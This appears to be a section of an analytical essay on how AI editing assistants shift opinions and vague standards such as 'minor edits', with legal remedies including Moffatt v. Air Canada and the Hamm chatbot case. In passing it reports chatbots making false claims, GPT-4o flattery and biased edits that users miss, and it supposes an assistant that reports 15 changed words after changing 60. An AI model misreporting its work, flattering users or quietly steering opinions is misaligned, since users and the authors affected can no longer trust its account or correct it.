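Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, studied how people use words as well as how often. They compared more than 37,000 papers on language technology from before and after ChatGPT's release. For each word, they measured its similarity to the words used most like it. A drop in similarity usually means that people are using the word in more varied contexts. Words that had become more frequent showed a weak tendency towards such a drop. This measure comes closer to detecting a change of meaning than a word count does, but changes in the field's topics could explain part of the result.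 The measure also can't show whether authors now call smaller improvements "significant".

The trend extends beyond English and academic writing. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words AI models overuse had become more common in news writing, though the increase was smaller than in scientific English.

### How editing moves opinions

An assistant can influence what people think about a topic as well as how they write about it. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI suggested how to continue their sentences, favouring one side. Both the texts and the participants' answers to a later survey moved towards that side, and most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased.

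Tsirtsis and colleagues found that asking a model to edit a post can have a similar effect. They told the models to preserve the author's voice and meaning, but the edits still changed how strongly posts supported or opposed a topic. In one collection, a model from Google's Gemma family made posts more favourable to every topic except atheism. The main analysis included only edited posts that stayed on the author's side, so an author who checked that a post still supported gun control would have found that it did, and might well have called the edit minor.

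One mathematical model treats the AI as an "invisible neighbor" of everyone in a social network, always pulling them towards the same opinion. If the AI edits a post to be slightly more positive, readers become slightly more positive, and the AI then edits their posts in the same direction. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 people, average opinion eventually shifted by up to 8.9 times the bias from editing everyone's opinion once. The effect was smaller when people held more firmly to their original views.

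If editing can amplify opinions in this way, it might do the same for standards. A colleague who picks up a loose use of "minor" from a forwarded report might repeat it in instructions to their own assistant. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

Sometimes the source of a bias is easy to find. Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested the feature on X that has Grok explain a post, using 78 posts about abortion. Grok supported the author's position more often when the author opposed abortion. The cause appeared to be one of the feature's four guidelines, an instruction to challenge mainstream narratives. Without that guideline, the bias was no longer statistically significant. So one guideline chosen by a company can affect how a very large number of readers understand other people's posts.

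### Where people draw a line

Whether AI systems change vague standards depends on where people draw the line for a word, which none of this work on vocabulary and opinions measured. The nearest evidence is in Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). They showed people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad.

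Fifty people chose "more sad" for 53% of the sets. The researchers trained an image-recognition system on these answers, and it classified 65% of the sets as "more sad". New participants then judged each set on their own before seeing the system's answer. They chose "more sad" for 49.9% of the sets at the start, 56.3% on average while working with the system, and 61.4% by the last block of trials. People who worked with human partners showed no such increase.

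The participants placed faces on a scale from happy to sad, and the point at which they said "sad" moved towards the AI's. This differs in two ways from a change in what counts as "minor". The researchers knew the correct answer for each set of faces, whereas neither 20 words nor 100 is the correct limit for a minor edit. The AI also gave a verdict on every set, while an editing assistant may only describe its changes now and then. The lack of a correct answer might make people easier to influence, since they have no fact to rely on, but it might also leave them free to ignore the AI.

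A standard may move even when the AI expresses no verdict. In 2018 the psychologist David Levari and colleagues showed people dots ranging from blue to purple and asked which were blue. As blue dots became rare, people began to call purplish dots blue, even when the researchers warned them about the effect or paid them to resist it. The same happened with threatening faces and unethical proposals.

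Editing could work the same way. If an assistant almost always changes between 60 and 100 words, users will rarely see an edit of fewer than 20, and they may start to count some 60-word edits as minor. If it rarely rewrites a whole page, they may start to call a changed paragraph major, which would make their standard stricter. In either case, the AI developer would have affected the standard just by determining what size of edit most people see.

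However, this effect doesn't always go in the same direction. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people looking for cancerous cells, notes that people are usually more reluctant to report something when it is rare. The direction can depend on whether they learn after each answer if they were right, and nobody can give users that feedback on "minor".

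Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by asking the same people, every few months, whether changes of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 words to a two-page report are minor. If AI systems are moving the standard, answers should shift more among people who use an assistant for editing than among those who don't, and shift again after an update that changes how the assistant edits.

### When users train the model

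In the long run, users also influence the AI. If developers train new models on what people write and how they rate the results, the AI is not completely stubborn, and *b* in the formula is more than zero. If enough users insist on small edits, they could lower the default.

A model trained on people's judgements doesn't always match their average, though. Glickman and Sharot's image system turned a 53% preference into a 65% one, which they traced to inconsistency in the answers. When they trained the system on almost perfectly accurate answers with a 3% bias, it reproduced the 3%. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it called every set "more sad". People's verdicts on borderline cases of a vague word are inconsistent in the same way. If slightly more users accept 60-word edits as minor than reject them, a model trained on their verdicts might treat such edits as minor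 every time. Users' own ratings also helped to produce GPT-4o's flattery, which is another reason not to assume that feedback gives people the standards they want.

It also matters which users the model learns from. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed an AI that starts with no view of its own in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. At each step, the AI combines its previous output with a weighted average of people's current beliefs, and those beliefs then move partway towards its new output. Even this AI changes what people end up believing, because the weights determine whose beliefs count most.

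In one version, people belong to a majority or a minority and talk mainly within their own group. If the majority is twice as large and the AI gives it more than 80% of the weight, people end up further from the truth than they would without the AI. Giving extra weight to the minority helps only when the groups are moderately separated. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that some choices of weights help if the AI updates slowly, but hardly any reliably help if it updates quickly, because it is then learning from beliefs it has only just influenced.

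This is awkward for anyone who wants the AI to follow its users more closely. A model retrained every week on what people call "minor" would move away from its old default sooner, but much of what it learned would be its own earlier usage, repeated by users. A model retrained less often would keep the old default longer but learn more from what people thought independently.

The model of Acemoglu and colleagues assumes that there is a truth to learn. Although "minor" has no true limit, their results about whose views count still apply. Suppose most of an assistant's users are tidying up emails and a few are lawyers, for whom one changed word can alter a contract. An assistant that learns a single standard from all of them will learn mostly from the emails, and if the lawyers adapt to it, they will become less careful than their work requires. Acemoglu and colleagues found that several local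 systems, each learning from the people who know its topic, improved learning on every topic, and that replacing them with one global system worsened learning on at least one topic. A separate assistant for contracts could keep the lawyers' standard if its developer trained it on what lawyers call minor.

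## How users and outsiders can correct the score

A user can't retrain a model that interprets "minor" too loosely, but they can ask what it takes the word to mean or give it a numerical limit before it starts. If it goes too far, they may have a claim against the company that runs it. These remedies all take time, effort or money, and they help the user more than they help the colleague who wrote the report.

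### Asking the assistant what it assumes

Sterken and Kirkpatrick list eleven things a model should do to handle context as people do in conversation, and call the list CONTEXT-ALIGN. Several concern general competence, such as working out whom "he" refers to or recognising a hint. Four would directly help a user correct the score:

| Item | What the model should do | In the editing example |
|---|---|---|
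| 3. Scoreboard updating | Update the score with each contribution and repair it after a breakdown | Apply a stricter limit to the next edit once the user has complained about 60 words |
| 5. Accommodation | Take in corrections without making the user repeat earlier information | Accept "No, under 20" without asking for the whole request again |
| 9. Defective contexts | Point out misunderstandings and ask the user to resolve ambiguities | Notice that "minor" could mean 20 words or 100, and ask |
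| 10. Transparency | Let users ask how it understands the context, so that they can correct it | Answer the question "How much are you going to change?" |

Sterken and Kirkpatrick also propose that users and models negotiate the context openly. A user could ask, "What do you think my goal is here?" If the assistant replies that the user wants a polished report, the user could explain that they only want the mistakes removed. Correcting the goal could help more than correcting the limit, because it also affects which words the assistant changes. Another suggestion is to let users adjust a model's values by degrees, as in "Be 20% more honest". That would work poorly for "minor", because a user who asks for edits to be 20% smaller has to know how large they would have been.

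The assistant's answer may not describe what it would have done, because its training needn't have given it a definite limit. The answer is still useful, because if the assistant replies "up to 100 words", the user can reject that figure before editing starts. If they accept it, they have to check the file to find out whether the assistant went over, and can complain if it did.

Item 10 helps only users who think to ask. Item 9 makes the model responsible instead, but when the user and the model unknowingly mean different things by "minor", the model has no sign that anything is wrong. It would have to take into account that users differ in what they mean by the word, and treat that as a reason to ask.

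Sterken and Kirkpatrick doubt that current models can meet the full list, and they lean towards thinking that the obstacles can't be overcome even in principle. That seems too pessimistic for these four items. An assistant needs no new architecture to state its limit before it edits, and editable memory already lets users correct some of what a system has stored about them.

### Replacing the word with a number

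A limit such as "Change no more than 20 words" is easy to check, and nobody can stretch it later by calling a change "minor". But the user has to choose the number before knowing what the report needs, and if it is too low, the assistant will stop with obvious mistakes left in the text.

A number also doesn't remove what the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called open texture. In *Verifiability* (1945), he asked what we would say if a creature that seemed to be a cat grew gigantic, or came back to life after dying. Our use of the word "cat" gives no answer, because nobody has had to decide such a case. Waismann distinguished this from vagueness, which more precise rules can reduce. No definition provides for everything that might happen, so even a word with no doubtful cases today could acquire some later.

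Hart applied the idea to law, using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. The people who made the rule were thinking of ordinary traffic and the peace of the park, and had not considered whether that peace was worth more than a child's fun. Somebody has to decide that when the toy car turns up, because the definition of "vehicle" doesn't settle it.

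The phrase "changed word" is also unclear in some cases. Suppose the colleague has misspelled a client's name 31 times. An assistant that strictly follows the limit will correct 20 of them and leave 11, which is worse than correcting all or none. It might also move a 150-word paragraph to another page without changing a word, or redraw a chart. The user could add that a repeated correction counts once and that moved text counts in full, but then someone has to decide whether "organise" and "organisation" are the same correction.

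Some limits are so obvious that nobody states them. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) gives the example of a chatbot telling someone who is upset about politics to do whatever makes them feel better. Taken literally, this advice permits bullying their co-workers, and only the context rules that out. Likewise, a 20-word limit taken literally permits deleting a "not" and reversing the report's finding.

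It therefore helps to give the purpose along with the number, as in "Fix mistakes, keep her style, change under 20 words, and ask me about anything else." The last instruction doesn't mention the misspelled client name, but it makes clear that the user decides what to do about it.

### Reading doubtful terms against the drafter

Under the contract law rule of *contra proferentem*, roughly "against the one who puts it forward", a court prefers the reading of an unclear term that is worse for the party that supplied it. Trans-Lex's *Interpretation against the party that supplied the term*, an entry in a collection of commercial law principles, applies the rule only if doubts remain after ordinary interpretation. If an insurer's policy covers "flooding" and it's unclear whether a burst pipe counts, a court first considers the rest of the policy. If that doesn't settle the question, the court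 decides for the customer.

Legislatures have adopted versions of the rule. Ireland's *Consumer Rights Act 2022* gives a doubtful term in a consumer contract the meaning most favourable to the consumer. A California statute from 1872, quoted in Wiki Law School's *Contracts/Contra proferentem*, resolves uncertainty in a contract against "the party who caused the uncertainty to exist".

The rule fits a deployer's system prompt poorly. The hidden instruction to count up to 100 changed words as minor is clear, so it leaves no doubt to resolve. The doubtful phrase is "minor edits", which the user supplied, and a court that applied the rule mechanically would read it against the user and allow all 100 words. The user also never agreed to the system prompt. A deployer that relied on it would first have to explain how it became part of any agreement.

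The rule fits much better when the deployer chose the word. Suppose a user clicks a button labelled "Minor edits only". The deployer supplied the phrase and the user could only accept or decline it, so any remaining doubt should count against the deployer. This may hold even if the deployer bought the software from another company. According to vLex's *Section 2.20 Ambiguities Should Be Construed Against the Drafter* (2016), which cites a Missouri case, a party needn't have drafted the words for the rule to apply, as long as it adopted and submitted them.

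California's wording might help even a user who typed "minor edits" instead of clicking a button, because the deployer knew which limit its assistant would apply and could have removed the uncertainty with one sentence. The deployer could reply that it did not cause the uncertainty, since the meaning of "minor" was already uncertain.

Even where the rule applies, it doesn't set a standard. A user who complains that an assistant changed 60 words will want "minor" to mean 20. Another, whose assistant stopped at 20 and left mistakes in a job application, will want it to mean 100. The rule favours both users, so the deployer can't use it to decide where to set the limit. The deployer can avoid the problem by telling users how many words the assistant may change.

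The rule has also weakened somewhat. *Flipping the Script* (Horton, 2009) reported that courts had long applied it strictly to standard-form contracts but struggled to explain why, and that American states were beginning to abandon the strict version. Some courts had refused to let customers sue as a group because they thought an ambiguous contract required evidence about each customer. An AI company could make that argument more easily, since every user has had a different conversation. Few people would sue alone over 40 unwanted words. Businesses can also agree in their contracts that the rule won't apply.

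OpenAI handles ambiguity in its own rules differently. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the Spec's preamble should help resolve doubts about how to apply the document. Interpreting rules by the drafter's purposes is sensible when everyone shares those purposes. It offers a user little protection if the purpose itself is the problem, as it would be if a deployer set a generous limit to keep its assistant from interrupting.

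### Holding the company to what its chatbot said

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver after a grandmother's death in Ontario. The site's chatbot said that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for flights there and back and, within a week, applied for a partial refund. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides couldn't agree on a refund.

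In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers didn't have to check one page against another. Air Canada also relied on contract terms but never produced them. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

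In his 2024 commentary on the case, Barry Sookman calls the decision incremental because earlier law had focused on automated tools that companies programmed in advance. A German court went further in May 2026. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose chatbot told a questioner that the company's two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither had completed specialist training. Aesthetify replied that the chatbot worked autonomously, that the claim appeared nowhere on its website, and that people know AI makes mistakes.

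The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all of this and treated the answers as the company's own commercial conduct. It noted that the company had easily stopped the false answers after the association complained. It also thought that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted chatbots. The court allowed an appeal. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar decision in the United States, but it describes a California law that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, though they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

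Courts may treat a chatbot's promises differently from its statements of fact. In a Chinese case, a chatbot invented a university campus, insisted that it existed, and said it would pay the user 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the user's claim. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the court found that an AI system can't make legally binding statements of intent, that the developer hadn't authorised the chatbot to speak for the company, and that the user hadn't shown any harm. Ivy Liang's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* adds that the judgment is final and that clear warnings to users remain essential. By contrast, *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a legal commentary, argues that a business should stand behind a chatbot that speaks for it. It discusses a Reddit post from February 2026 about a chatbot that invented an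 80% discount and a customer who then placed an order worth more than £8,000.

These cases would help the editing user most if the assistant had reported a false number. If it changed 60 words and reported 15, its report is as plainly wrong as the statement about bereavement fares. But if it reported "a few minor edits", the company can argue that 60 is minor by a reasonable standard. The user would also have to show a loss, perhaps a contract that a client cancelled because of a change. And if the assistant had promised to change no more than 20 words, a court that followed the Hangzhou decision might not treat the promise as the company's.

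The Hamm court left open whether a company is also responsible for answers that a slanted question provokes. That could matter if the user had asked, "Those were only minor edits, right?" and the assistant had agreed.

Liability also gives companies a reason to make their assistants say less. After the complaint, Aesthetify instructed its chatbot to answer questions about specialists neutrally and added a filter that removed the German word for "specialist" from its answers. That stopped the false claims. A deployer could similarly stop its assistant from calling edits "minor" without making the edits any smaller. The assistant might just say "I've edited the report", which would be hard to sue over, but the user would learn almost nothing from it.

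### The colleague who is not in the chat

The colleague can't ask the assistant what it assumes, and she didn't choose the number. She has no agreement with the deployer, and the assistant has told her nothing she could hold the company to.

Accommodation doesn't cover the colleague either. She doesn't know there is anything to object to, so her silence isn't evidence that she accepts the changes. The user's silence shows at most that the user doesn't mind 60 changes, and the user may have less reason to object than the colleague does, since the user gets a tidier report while she loses her wording.

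One goal of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) was to prevent serious harm to "users or others", which includes people outside the chat. But it would hardly count as serious harm if a colleague found her sentences rewritten.

Courts sometimes let outsiders bring claims. The association in the Hamm case sued on behalf of consumers in general. Later the same month, the Munich Regional Court (LG München I, 2026) held a search engine's operator directly liable for false statements about companies in its AI-generated overviews, which the court regarded as the operator's own content. According to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, the operator was Google and the companies were two Munich publishers. So people other than the one a chatbot was addressing can have a legal claim, even if, as Löhr thinks, the responsibility that comes with speech is normally owed only to the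 person addressed. These cases are about false statements, however, and would probably not help a colleague who just dislikes 60 accurate changes.

One way to protect her is to require her agreement. The assistant could mark its changes as suggestions for her to accept or reject, so nobody would need to decide what "minor" means. This takes up her time, and the report has to wait if she is on holiday. The assistant may also be unable to contact her and have to take the user's word that she agreed. If there are twelve authors, any one of them could delay even a change to a comma. An author also shouldn't always have a veto. If the report gives a wrong dose for a medicine, the dose should be corrected even if she wants to keep her wording.

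Another way is to set the standard outside the chat. An office might agree that anyone can correct spelling and punctuation in a colleague's report, but that all other changes go to the author. Nothing said in a chat could loosen this rule, and the colleague could have a say in making it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that the norms of good conversation differ between fields such as science, politics and creative work, which is a reason to prefer local standards to one standard for every user.

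The Hamm court also looked outside the chat for the meaning of "specialist". It asked what an average, reasonably attentive consumer understands by the word, and the judges relied on their own knowledge as members of that public. A court could similarly ask what users of editing software understand by a "minor edit", but it would have less guidance, because nothing defines minor edits the way German professional rules define medical specialists.

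An outside standard also leaves some cases undecided. For example, the office's rule doesn't settle whether a wrong date is a spelling mistake. Whoever writes the standard also gains control over other people's work. If the deployer writes it, the colleague is again bound by a limit somebody else chose.

### The case for delegating

An assistant that asked about every doubtful change would be nearly useless. If it edited ten reports a day, each with a dozen doubtful changes, the user would have to answer 120 questions and might finish sooner without it. They would probably start clicking "yes" without reading, so their recorded consent would involve no judgement. Even Sterken and Kirkpatrick, who want more checking, object to systems that leave users to prevent every misunderstanding.

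People also often delegate such judgements to each other. A manager who asks an editor to tidy up a report doesn't expect to be asked about each comma. After months of good edits, a user may reasonably trust the assistant's sense of what is "minor" more than their own, particularly when writing in a second language.

This argument is convincing for the user's own documents. It is weaker for a colleague's report, because a user can delegate only the discretion they have. If the colleague let the user finish the report however they liked, the user can pass that freedom on to the assistant, but if the colleague asked only for typing errors to be caught, the user's trust in the assistant doesn't permit it to do more.

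The argument also leaves room for some kinds of checking. How much an assistant should ask depends on how hard a change is to undo and whether the person it affects will see it in time. The assistant could correct spelling without asking, keep a copy of the original, and mark anything that alters a sentence as a suggestion. It would then need to ask only before sending the report to a client, because nobody can take the changes back after that. This would replace a dozen questions per report with one, but it protects the colleague only if someone shows her the marked-up version before it goes out.
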